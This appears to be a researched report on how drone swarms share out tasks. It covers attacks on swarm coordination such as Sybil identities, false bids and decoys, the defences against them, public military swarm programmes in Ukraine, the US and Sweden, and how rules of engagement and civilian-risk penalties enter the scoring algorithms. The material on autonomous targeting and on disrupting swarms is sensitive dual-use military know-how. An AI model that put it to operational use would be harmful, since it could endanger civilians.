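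A signature proves who sent a bid but doesn't prove that the bid is true. If C's software is faulty, or someone has captured C with its keys intact, the bid of 50 still arrives correctly signed.

One machine can also pose as several drones (a Sybil attack). If each drone may hold one task, a machine with three identities can block three sites. It can also outvote honest drones wherever the team decides by majority. A fixed list of members and keys, loaded before take-off, prevents this as long as the keys stay secret, but it doesn't suit a swarm that accepts new drones during the mission.

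*Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (Gil, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) presents a defence that examines the radio signal and doesn't require distributing keys. Messages that one robot sends under ten names all come from the same place, so they don't reach the receiver along different paths as messages from ten real robots would. In experiments with quadrotors serving ground robots over commercial Wi-Fi radios, the method detected more than 96% of the spoofers.

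Such evidence is noisy, so it can support only probabilistic guarantees, according to *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020). In *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025), robots therefore take into account how confident they are in their judgements of one another. Weight is another problem for small drones. Passive methods need bulky sets of antennas, according to *Lightweight Sybil-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks by Multipath Manipulation* (2019), which uses small reflecting tags on the robot instead. None of these methods helps if a single real drone sends false information under its own identity.

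### A genuine member with a false bid

Teammates can check whether a bid is physically possible. If a task is worth $V_j$ and loses $\lambda$ points a minute, a drone at distance $d_{ij}$ with top speed $v_{\max}$ can't honestly bid more than

$$V_j - \lambda\,\frac{d_{ij}}{v_{\max}}.$$

The school is initially worth 100 points and loses five a minute. A drone four kilometres away that flies 500 metres a minute needs at least eight minutes to reach it, so its teammates can reject any bid above 60. But a captured drone can bid 60, win and stay away. The check also requires the bidder's position from a source other than the bidder, such as a teammate's camera.

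*Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026) goes further by eliminating announced bids. Each robot estimates where its teammates are, calculates everyone's bids from those positions and runs the auction on its own. This prevents a robot from sending an inflated bid, but the others have to estimate its position well, and they can't tell from its position alone whether its camera works.

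The team has to compare each drone's bids with the work it completes to catch one that makes believable bids and does nothing. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, using a simulated pickup service with real taxi demand from San Francisco. A central server assigned requests according to reported positions, so a false position worked much like a false bid. One vehicle that attracted requests and ignored them could destabilize a fleet with 35 honest vehicles.

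Their monitor compares reported positions with an independent reference and records which vehicles complete their pickups. It removes a vehicle from planning when either check gives strong evidence of misreporting. The position check caught some misreporting vehicles early but was less reliable when the position errors were small. The pickup record took longer to identify them, but its detection didn't depend on the size of the error. Using both checks left the fewest misreporting vehicles active. Removing them didn't undo the earlier damage, and the fleet recovered more easily when it had spare vehicles.

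This defence would be harder to use in a swarm with poor links. The position check needed 67 minutes of reports before it could classify a vehicle, which is longer than many small drones can fly. Francos and colleagues also note that lost communication or a hardware fault can look like misconduct in the service record. An uncompromised drone that loses its link behind a ridge might then be removed from the team, and in their system removal is permanent.

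Making assignments final doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (2025), a request won by a false report then stays blocked until it expires, but if the planner may revise assignments, false reports can keep redirecting honest vehicles.

A swarm can also test its members. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes mixing real tasks with small probing tasks, such as a quick flight to a given place, and combining the trust scores of several drones in doubtful cases. The probes use flying time, and a drone that behaves well in tests may still fail at an important real task.

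### Discarding extreme values

Drones often need to agree on a measurement, such as the position of a stranded car, as well as on which drone goes there. If they repeatedly average their neighbours' values, one drone that never changes its value can pull all the others to it. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, studied a rule that limits this influence. Each drone assumes that at most $F$ of its neighbours send false values. It discards up to $F$ of the highest values above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own.

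Suppose a drone has the value 10 and receives 9, 11, 12 and 100. With $F = 1$, it drops 9 and 100 and moves to 11, whereas a plain average would move it to 28.4. The rule keeps honest drones within the range of their original values, but a drone that sends false values can still influence where in that range they end up.

The drones also need enough links to agree after discarding so much. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones in it, at least one contains a drone with $r$ or more neighbours outside its group. When up to $F$ neighbours of any honest drone may lie, and each liar sends everyone the same value, $(2F+1)$-robustness is enough. A team of $n$ drones can be at most $\lceil n/2 \rceil$-robust, so meeting this condition for $F = 1$ requires at least five drones. If there are at most $F$ liars in the whole team, the exact requirement is a related condition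 called $(F+1, F+1)$-robustness. In a team of three with one liar, this means every pair needs a direct link, so the line A–B–C fails.

A swarm with many links can still fail to agree if each drone has too few links outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four drones in which every drone is linked to all of its own group and to two drones in the other. If one group starts at 0, the other starts at 10, and $F = 2$, each drone discards both values from the other group, so the groups never agree even though no drone sends a false value.

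Lost links make this worse, because a team whose drones each lose up to $k$ incoming links can count on only $(r-k)$-robustness. The proof by LeBlanc and colleagues allows the network to change over time, provided it is sufficiently robust at least once in every fixed number of rounds. In their simulation of 14 nodes with one liar, about half the links were missing in nine rounds out of ten, but every tenth round had the complete network. The honest nodes still agreed, only more slowly.

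An auction among honest drones could combine links from different rounds, but this proof needs enough links in the same round. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) describes a version that counts links over a time window. Neither version helps a drone that has only one neighbour for the whole mission, because with $F = 1$ the drone discards every value that differs from its own, and with $F = 0$ it has no protection.

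The rule also doesn't fit the bidding, because the winning bid is an extreme value by design. Discarding the highest bid for site 1 would remove A's honest 9. A new discovery can also look like an outlier, as when only one drone has seen the hiker. According to *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), new information can spread under this rule only after at least $F+1$ cooperative drones have observed it.

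*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* describes a method in which robots accuse teammates they catch misbehaving and build a shared blocklist from the accusations. It reports that one observer is enough for new information to spread through the swarm, and that the method works in tests with hundreds of robots. The method also needs fewer links, because tolerating $F$ misbehaving robots requires the network to stay connected after the loss of any $F$ robots, instead of any $2F$. But a robot has to observe the misbehaviour, which is difficult when the liar is out of sight.

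### Deposits on a shared ledger

Robots can also make false reports expensive. Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo introduced a method that uses a blockchain, a shared ledger that the robots keep copies of, with built-in rules for accepting reports. In early experiments, robots had to agree on the proportion of tile colours on a floor while some of them were Byzantine, meaning that they behaved arbitrarily because of a fault or tampering.

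*A Blockchain Framework for Equitable and Secure Task Allocation in Robot Swarms* (Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to dividing work. The robots map landmarks and deposit digital tokens with each report. Once reports about the same place have enough deposits behind them, the side with more tokens wins and splits the other side's deposits among its members. A robot that keeps lying runs out of tokens and loses influence.

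In simulations with 15 robots, of which up to four were malicious, errors in the confirmed landmark positions stayed low. The malicious robots still delayed the search, because robots planned their routes using reports that were still unconfirmed. Checking all of these reports could reduce this delay, but Zhao and colleagues expect it to make the search far less efficient. Their method assumes that Byzantine robots control no more than a third of the tokens.

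A ledger also needs communication. If the network splits, the drones on each side may accept different reports and act on them before the copies of the ledger can be merged. *Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (2022) uses a ledger intended to tolerate such splits, but merging the copies later can't undo what the drones have already done.

### Decoys and honest mistakes

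A decoy can mislead a swarm even when every drone is honest. Suppose B sees an orange jacket on an empty raft and reports a person in the water. The defences against lying drones don't catch the error, because the report has a valid signature, B is nearby, and B has a good service record.

Allocation amplifies the effect of B's perception error. If B kept the sighting to itself, only B would waste a trip. Once the raft is on the shared list, it can draw whichever drone bids highest away from real work, or two drones if the plan calls for two. *UAV Marketplace Simulation Tool for BVLOS Operations* (2025) models a related case in which faulty drones falsely report a person near their own position during a forest fire, and teammates lose search time.

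The uncertainty of a sighting can also be lost when drones share it. If B's software assigns a 60% probability to having detected a person and a rescue is worth 100 points, the expected value is 60. If the shared list includes only the location and the value of 100, the other drones treat the sighting as certain. Sending the confidence with the sighting helps, but a good decoy can also produce high confidence.

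### Sending a second drone

Engineers often propose that a second drone confirm a sighting before the team acts on it. Suppose a search area contains 100 people and 900 objects that look like people. The first drone recognizes 90% of the people and mistakes 10% of the lookalikes for people. A second drone with the same error rates then checks every object the first reported, and the team accepts only the objects that both drones report as people.

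| Check | People accepted | Lookalikes accepted | Share of accepted sightings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Second drone, independent errors | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Second drone repeats half of the false sightings | 81 | 45 | 36% |
| Second drone repeats all of them | 81 | 90 | 53% |

Independent confirmation removes most false sightings, though the team now misses 19 people instead of 10. The benefit disappears if both drones make the same mistakes, which is likely when they have the same camera and software and a decoy is built to deceive them. Checking with a different sensor or from a different angle is therefore more useful than adding an identical drone.

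If each second look takes two minutes, checking the 180 reported objects takes six hours of drone time. Each one also needs at least a request and an answer. When half of all messages fail at random, both get through on the first attempt only one time in four. Repeating the messages improves the odds, but *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on assigning weapons to targets, warns that radio emissions can reveal the drones' positions.

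*Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) combines an auction for search sectors with joint verification of targets. In simulation, eight drones succeeded in 93% of missions when a quarter of the team was degraded. This is encouraging for coping with failed drones, but it doesn't measure how many decoys the verification would catch.

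The second drone may be faulty or captured, and could then reject a real sighting or confirm a false one. Requiring two of three drones to agree prevents one bad drone from deciding alone, but it takes another flight and more messages.

Requiring confirmation before an attack protects against decoys only if a drone that gets no answer does not attack. If its software treats silence as agreement, the drone can attack without confirmation whenever the link is broken.

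## How much of this do military swarms do today?

Assigning targets involves two choices: what to attack and which drone attacks it. The auctions in robotics research cover only the second. In most of the attacks and demonstrations on public record as of late 2026, people chose what to attack. Drones running software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, reportedly settle among themselves which of them strikes, but usually in groups of three.

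| System | What the drones did | Who chose what to attack | Who decided which drone went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Shahed salvos | Attacks on Ukraine by hundreds of drones | People | People, before launch |
| Operation Spiderweb (Ukraine, June 2025) | Attack on Russian airbases by 117 drones | People | People |
| Auterion tank demonstration (US, 2026) | Five drones hit one tank | Operator | Not reported |
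| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Bombing, usually with three drones | Operator, according to the company | Drones |
| Multi-drone control (Ukraine, 2026) | Cargo delivery | No attack | Not reported; software plans the routes |
| Swedish strike test (January 2026) | One drone bombed one vehicle | The drone's software | Only one drone |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (US) | In development | Not public | Not public |

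### Salvos, shared plans and swarms

"Swarm" is one of the most overused words in the war in Ukraine, according to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis on a Ukrainian military news site. A hundred drones that take off together and fly pre-programmed routes are a large salvo. Drones can also follow a plan synchronized before take-off without communicating with one another, which can look much like a swarm from the ground. A group comes close to a real swarm when its members exchange information, redistribute targets after losses and change their behaviour together.

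Russia launches hundreds of Shahed-type drones at a time, mixed with decoys and flying varied routes, to overload Ukrainian air defences. Militarnyi knows of no public evidence that these drones negotiate targets or redistribute missions after losses. Some decoys may relay communications during complex raids, which would let the drones coordinate but wouldn't prove that they do. Outsiders mostly see flight paths and wreckage, so they could easily miss a few drones swapping targets on the way.

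In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones that it had smuggled close to them. Each drone reportedly had its own pilot, according to the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). The headline of Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* nevertheless uses "swarms" for both this operation and an Iranian Shahed attack on Israel. Nobody seems to have counted how often the word is used this loosely, but the press has called the first four entries in the table swarms, and only for Swarmer's is there a report of drones dividing an attack among themselves.

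### Tests before the war in Ukraine

After testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, in 2016, the US Defense Department reported "collective decision-making" among the drones. Two programmes at its research agency, DARPA, then worked on dividing a mission among aircraft. DARPA tested one of them, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), in Arizona in 2018, with up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones standing in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives, and they faced simulated air defences. By DARPA's account, they divided the objectives among themselves, responded to targets that appeared during the mission, and carried on when they lost communications and GPS.

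The other programme, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), aimed at swarms of up to 250 small air and ground robots for operations in cities. At its final field experiment in 2021, one operator directed 130 real and 30 simulated vehicles, according to Raytheon, one of the contractors. CODE is more relevant to target assignment because its aircraft had to share out objectives under bad communications, whereas OFFSET mainly demonstrated how many machines one person could direct.

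Israeli officials said in 2021 that their military had used a swarm of small drones to locate, identify and attack militants in Gaza. The military doesn't appear to have discussed swarming since then, according to To Vima's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from September 2025. The report also lists China among the countries pursuing the technology. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group announced a flight of 119 fixed-wing drones in 2017, but the size of a formation doesn't show how its drones would divide targets.

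### Two bombers over a trench

The *Journal* report contains the most detailed public account of drones coordinating an attack among themselves. In a common mission with Swarmer's software, a reconnaissance drone and two drones carrying small bombs attack a Russian trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones then decide which of them drops bombs and when. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times.

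If one bomber is enough, there are only two to choose from, but no person makes the choice. The officer normally used three drones and knew of units that had used eight. Swarmer had tested 25 and was preparing to test more than 100. Bob Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, said the operations fell short of what many would consider a full swarm, but that even a little autonomous teamwork would be impressive.

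It is unclear from the report who chooses the trench. The operator chooses it if they give the command to engage after seeing what the reconnaissance drone has found, but the drones choose it if the operator gives that command when assigning the zone, before anybody has seen a trench.

Swarmer's statements support the first reading. Alex Fink, the company's US chief executive, described two modes to the news agency AFP (Malay Mail, 2026). In one, several drones fly to an area autonomously and human pilots take over to attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Fink said the technology was not ready to decide what counts as a valid target.

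*NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) describes software that also leaves the target and the final decision to the operator. The software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival. An allocation algorithm could combine the same three factors into a score. The operator may not know which drone did the job, according to dev.ua's profile of the company.

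We can learn little about any of this from Swarmer's best-known figure. Fink and Westlake write that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. According to the company's description for investors, published by Renaissance Capital, these were missions by drones equipped with its operating system, "at varying degrees of autonomy", so the total could include a single drone under close human control. The officer's figure of a hundred or so missions is much smaller, but it comes from a user and concerns the swarm software itself.

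Danylo Tsvok, a Ukrainian official, told AFP in May 2026 that drone swarms were "currently in the testing phase" and that there was much he couldn't discuss. This seems to conflict with the *Journal*'s account of routine use more than eight months earlier. Tsvok may have meant larger or more autonomous groups. The two statements could both be true if a few units regularly use small teams of drones while larger swarms are still in trials.

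### Five aim points on one tank

Auterion, which makes software and onboard computers for drones, demonstrated an attack to Bloomberg's Katrina Manson on a farm in Maryland. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of Manson's article, describes five quadcopters, carrying chalk instead of explosives, taking off and forming a V. On a handheld screen, the operator zoomed in on the lead drone's camera feed, selected five patches of pixels on a working Cold War tank, and pressed one button. The drones each locked on to their own patch, flew the last 200 metres autonomously, and hit the side of the tank one after another.

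So the operator chose the tank and every point of impact. Software may have matched the drones to the five points, but the article doesn't explain how. The matching made little difference, because two drones that swapped points would still have hit the same tank.

An earlier test came closer to target assignment. On January 13, 2026, at a military range in Florida, one operator used three armed drones against three separate targets, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The targets were inflatable tanks. Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* reports that the operator assigned the objectives and authorized the use of lethal force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying and final guidance and kept the drones out of one another's way. Auterion called the test a global first. The video the Pentagon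 released can confirm the hits but not how the software divided the work.

In Ukraine, drones with Auterion's technology attack alone, so they do not divide targets among themselves. Lorenz Meier, the company's chief executive, told Manson that they had carried out 6,000 autonomous strikes, hundreds of them with software that helped identify the target. A representative of the Ukrainian armed forces was unable to comment. Meier said that a human commander always checks a target before the strike, although the technology can already complete the whole process without one.

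Auterion is one of 27 participants in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous swarms. In a trial in June 2026, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some companies' drones proposed attacks on white civilian Chevrolet pickups, and the human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official suspected that the software was relying on earlier training with white Toyota Hilux trucks in a desert.

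The pickups were outside the designated area of operations. A limit on the area should have excluded them even if the software classified them as military vehicles, but it evidently didn't stop those drones from proposing them as targets. Better bidding would not have helped either, because a flawless auction could still have sent exactly one drone to each pickup.

### A drone that ranks its own targets

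In the Swedish test, software chose the target, a decision that Swarmer and Auterion say they leave to people. A small drone flew over a snow-covered range in January 2026, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive on it. *Без втручання людей* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechRadar story, reports that people had set the limits and pressed the start button. Amir (2026) adds in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone relied on a map drawn by a human.

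The ranking software came from the Swedish company Scaleout, whose *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains that the drone gives every detected object a weighted score, updates the list as it flies and pursues the object at the top. If an object with a higher score appears, the drone can switch to it without asking anyone. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. People can set the scoring criteria before the mission, but they don't see which target the drone has chosen before it acts.

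This test involved only one drone. Scaleout describes shared target lists and handing targets from drone to drone as the next step. The test included the scoring that an auction needs, but not the exchange of bids that stops two drones from pursuing the same vehicle.

The specifications table in the company's article lists the test site as Karlskoga, hundreds of kilometres south of the Arctic Circle, although the article opens with a drone deep in the Swedish Arctic with no network connection. InternetUA reports that a standby pilot stayed connected to the drone throughout the test. The pilot never stepped in, so the software apparently didn't need the link, but the test didn't show what would happen without one. BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its press release about the event.

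Weapons that find their own targets predate the Swedish drone. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can detect and attack radar transmitters whose positions were unknown at launch. The Swedish drone's choice was closer to a commander's because it compared several kinds of object and gave one priority, while the Harpy looks for one kind of signal.

### Cargo, surveillance and software for mixed fleets

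*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system for carrying supplies to the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control for the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but gives no delivery figures. The description fits a central planner, and nothing in it suggests that the drones bid for deliveries.

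Altra, from the German company Helsing, also appears to plan centrally. It generates plans for swarms before launch, and its ground stations can designate a target, according to Janes.

Armies seem more willing to let drones divide up tasks among themselves when the tasks are surveillance. Saab's swarm for the Swedish army will start with reconnaissance, and its networked drones can share out tasks among themselves, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*. The Norwegian army has received surveillance drones with swarm software based on work at FFI, the country's defence research institute. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, the manufacturer's technical chief describes asking a swarm to find all enemy targets in an area and leaving the operator to decide what to do about them. If such a swarm searches one field twice and misses another,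 the operator gets a worse picture of the area, but the mistake doesn't itself cause an attack.

In January 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a single layer of software that would turn a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into tasks for many kinds of vehicle. The announcement (DIU, 2026) quotes a general who wants commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language, and who calls the human "the ethical decision maker".

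Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that by November the programme had advanced but its results were not yet public. An order to stop all vehicles on a road by nightfall doesn't list the targets or assign them to drones, so software has to do both. A central planner could do this and show the commander a finished list, or the drones could do it among themselves. The public descriptions of one operator commanding a fleet fit either design.

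### Which algorithm is it?

None of these companies or ministries names its allocation algorithm in the accounts above, so whether any of them uses CBBA or another auction is unknown. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, Swarmer's founder, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others and can decide independently, without a leader. That sounds more like each drone running the same planner on shared data than like an auction, where drones need to share only their bids. But drones could also share all their data and then bid. dev.ua mentions a trained model inside a framework of strict rules, so a neural network may make part of the allocation decision in Swarmer's system.

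The Ukrainian officer told the *Journal* that the drones had at one stage overloaded their network by exchanging too much information. Sharing everything would cause this, and so would constantly repeating bids, as drones do in standard CBBA.

The difference matters if the two bombers lose contact with each other just before reaching the trench. In an auction that treats silence as the absence of other bids, both would drop their bombs. If each drone runs a copy of the same planner on identical data, only one would. If the software makes each drone wait to hear from its partner, neither would. Swarmer has said its drones adapt when one runs out of battery, but its public statements don't cover this case.

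## How do commanders' priorities and rules of engagement enter the scoring?

The software in the Pentagon's prize challenge is meant to take orders in plain language, such as "photograph the bridges first and keep away from the hospital". For drones that bid for tasks, such an order must be translated into numbers and yes-or-no rules. "Bridges first" can become a higher score for bridges. "Keep away from the hospital" can become a deduction from the score of any task near it, or a rule that removes those tasks. Rules of engagement, the orders on when and how forces may use force, present the same choice between a deduction and a rule that removes tasks.

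### What a score contains

In the version of CBBA that Ponda and colleagues built for mixed teams, drone $i$'s score for task $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = R_j\,e^{-\lambda_j(\tau_{ij}-t_j)}\,u_j(\tau_{ij}) - F_i\,d_{ij}.$$

Here $R_j$ is the task's value, $t_j$ is the time the task opens and $\tau_{ij}$ is the time the drone arrives. The discount rate $\lambda_j$ sets how fast the value shrinks with delay. The factor $u_j$ is 1 inside the task's time window and 0 outside it. The last term subtracts a fuel penalty of $F_i$ points per kilometre over the distance $d_{ij}$.

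Suppose a drone can reach a bridge worth 100 points in ten minutes or a pumping station worth 60 points in two minutes. The bridge is five kilometres away and the pumping station is one kilometre away. Each kilometre flown subtracts one point for fuel. Both tasks are available from the start.

| Discount rate (per minute) | Value halves in about | Bridge | Pumping station | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
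| 0.05 | 14 minutes | 60.7 − 5 = 55.7 | 54.3 − 1 = 53.3 | Bridge |
| 0.06 | 12 minutes | 54.9 − 5 = 49.9 | 53.2 − 1 = 52.2 | Pumping station |

The commander valued the bridge more highly in both cases, but the drone's first choice depends on whether a photograph loses half its value in 14 minutes or 12. Few commanders would have an opinion on which rate is right.

The formula has no term for risk, but designers can subtract one as they do for fuel, by multiplying a weight by an estimate of the risk. A person chooses the weight before the flight, and software usually produces the estimate during the flight.

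### Who chooses the numbers

In the design by Ponda and colleagues, a mission control centre defines the task list, so its staff are well placed to set values and time windows. Engineers know the fuel costs, and each drone calculates its own arrival times. It is not obvious who should set the discount rate, because it looks like a technical setting but determines how much lateness matters.

Designers often set all the weights. Planning algorithms typically consider only the variables their designers identified at the start, with fixed weights (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*). Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, examined what happens when operators change the scoring formula during a mission. This lets operators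 adjust priorities as events unfold, but raising one weight changes how it trades off against all the others.

A language model can now translate a commander's instructions into plans or constraints for a swarm. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) proposes using one to turn an operator's words, gestures and preferences into a plan for the whole swarm. Because language models sometimes invent things, *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026) limits the model to translating speech into a fixed format that lists constraints and target identifiers, and a conventional planner does the rest. That planner will carry out a mistranslated order as reliably as a correct one, so the operator should read the translated list before it takes effect.

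The announced bid can also differ from the score that people intended, so someone who reads only the bids can misjudge the priorities behind them. To keep scores from rising as a drone claims more tasks, Ponda and colleagues based the fuel penalty on a task's distance from the drone's starting position instead of the distance the drone would really fly. In their simulations, the two methods produced equally efficient assignments. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* "warps" each score before the satellite announces it.

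### Rules that link several drones

Some rules of engagement call for drones with different equipment to cooperate. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* (Choi, Whitten and How, 2010) extends CBBA to handle such missions. When cooperation is preferred but not compulsory, the method splits the joint task into parts and adjusts the scores to favour cooperation. When it is compulsory, the drones eliminate tasks that would break the requirement. CBBA still converges with both additions.

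Whitten and colleagues (2011) covered more kinds of rule, including tasks that exclude one another. Their method puts linked tasks into a group and describes the links in a table. Suppose someone is in the water after a flood. Task 1 is to drop a raft, task 2 is to guide the drop with a camera, task 3 is to check the result, and task 4 is only to keep watch if no raft is available. These are the links:

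| Task | Requires | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drop the raft | Task 2 | Task 4 |
| 2. Guide the drop | Task 1 | Task 4 |
| 3. Check the result | Tasks 1 and 2 | Task 4 |
| 4. Keep watch | Nothing | Tasks 1, 2 and 3 |

The software stores a table with a number for each pair of tasks, which is 1 if one task requires the other, −1 if one excludes the other, and 0 if they are not linked. Higher numbers mark alternatives, where any one of several tasks will do. A second table holds time limits, such as a requirement that tasks 1 and 2 start within 20 seconds of each other.

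The links determine how drones bid:

- The check requires the drop and the guiding, but neither requires the check. A drone may bid for the check only when its list shows a winner for both of the others.
- The drop and the guiding require each other, so some drone has to claim one of them first. It then counts the rounds in which the other has no winner. If the count reaches a limit, it releases its task, and it has only a limited number of such attempts.
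- To win a task that excludes others, a drone has to beat the highest bid on each of them. The weights therefore settle which of two incompatible tasks goes ahead.

Whitten and colleagues tested this on a simulated military mission with 16 drones and up to 75 tasks. With the new rules, every assigned task met its constraints. Standard CBBA assigned about as many tasks, but as the task list grew, more of the tasks it assigned lacked a partner task and couldn't go ahead. *Decentralized planning for autonomous agents cooperating in complex missions*, Whitten's thesis behind the method, reports total scores up to three times as high with the new rules.

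The method still finished in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially as tasks are added, but it needed more computation and more messages than CBBA. According to Whitten and colleagues, its score calculations grew roughly with the square of the number of tasks, rather than in proportion to it as in CBBA. Its message count rose steadily with the number of tasks, while CBBA's stayed about the same. The extra messages are a drawback on a jammed network, and most of them came from drones claiming joint tasks and waiting for partners.

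The values in that simulation also set priorities. An attack on a confirmed hostile target was worth up to 100 points, a damage assessment 50, and a look at an unidentified object 10. A drone that could do either would usually have helped with an attack before identifying an unknown object. The researchers needed some numbers for their test, but a commander who used the same numbers would also adopt that preference.

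### When a linked rule meets a broken link

A drone can apply a rule about itself and one place without any messages, but rules that link drones depend on which messages each drone has received. If the network splits, one side may drop the raft while the other sends a drone to keep watch, although the table allows only one of these. A lost claim is less serious, since a drone that never receives a partner's claim eventually gives up the joint task. But if the partner claims the task and then withdraws, and only the withdrawal message is lost, the drone flies to the drop even though no partner will guide it.

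Limits on a total have the same weakness. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes assignment problems with a cap on some shared resource:

$$\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}\,x_{ij} \le b,$$

where $r_{ij}$ is what drone $i$ uses up on task $j$. Suppose no more than three drones may fly near a rescue helicopter's landing site. If the swarm splits in two and each side counts only its own drones, six may turn up. The planner could instead give permits to three particular drones before take-off. The limit then holds however the network splits, but nobody can replace a permit holder that crashes.

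Even with perfect links, these tables record only that a drone has claimed a task and when it plans to start. If the raft drop requires an earlier look at the swimmer, the rule ensures only that some drone has scheduled the look, not that it found a swimmer. Likewise, a failed identification would satisfy "identify before attacking" unless the software also checked the result just before the attack.

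### A penalty is not a ban

Suppose attack X is worth 10 points, its estimated risk to civilians is 0.3, and the designers weight that risk at 20. X scores $10 - 20 \times 0.3 = 4$. Attack Y has no such risk and scores 5. A single drone takes Y, so the penalty seems to have protected the people near X. But if a second drone is free, it takes X, because the auction accepts any score above zero. If the risk estimate falls to 0.2, X scores 6 and is chosen before Y.

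| Estimated risk at X | Score of X | One drone attacks | Two drones attack | Two drones, with X barred above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | X | X and Y | X and Y |
| 0.3 | 4 | Y | Y and X | Y only |
| 0.5 | 0 | Y | Y only | Y only |

A penalty lowers a target's rank, but only a hard constraint rules the target out. The penalty protected the people near X only while the swarm had too few drones to attack every target. If more drones are sent, the swarm can attack X as well, and those people lose that protection even though no one has changed a rule.

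The penalty sets a limit at a risk of 0.5, where X's score reaches zero. This limit comes from dividing X's value of 10 by the penalty weight of 20, not from anyone's decision about acceptable risk, so it moves whenever somebody changes the value. If a commander marks X as urgent by doubling its value to 20, X keeps a positive score at any risk below 1.

Penalties suit preferences better than strict prohibitions. In *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, rescue robots lower their bids for victims whose colour code doesn't match their own, so a mismatched robot may still go if nobody better is available. Ponda and colleagues wanted to prohibit mismatches, since a drone can't do a ground team's work, so they set the bid for a mismatched task to zero, which can't win even if nobody else wants the task.

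Software can also imitate a ban by giving the forbidden drone-task pair a very large cost, a common method according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation*. But the classic form of the problem requires every task to be assigned, so the solver will still choose the forbidden pair if every complete assignment includes it.

Priorities can also be hard constraints. Suppose one drone is left, and the clinic scores 40 and a farm scores 50 after deductions for travel. Assigning by score sends the drone to the farm, even if the rescuers gave clinics a higher priority. The same survey describes a priority constraint that prevents this. It rejects any assignment that leaves a task waiting when drones could cover it by giving up only lower-priority tasks.

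### Which rules can software apply?

Geographic limits, time limits and lists of protected sites work well as hard constraints. A drone needs only its position, a clock and a stored list to apply them, and people can set the limits and the list before the flight. These constraints can still fail if a jammer shifts the drone's position estimate or if a field hospital opened too recently to be on the list. The software also has to apply them at the right stage. In the Pentagon's Swarm Forge trial, the drones proposed targeting pickup trucks that were outside the area of operations.

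The rule "Do not attack if a person is within 100 metres" is less firm than it looks, because the system can apply it only when the software detects the person on camera.

Proportionality, the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage, fits neither form well. A weight of 20 fixes how much target value offsets a given risk to people, although the two have no common unit. The expected harm and military advantage also change during a flight. A bridge loses much of its military value once the enemy column has crossed it, and a road that was empty at take-off may fill with families. Each drone also scores only its own task, but the harm may come from several attacks together, such as two that close both roads out of a village.

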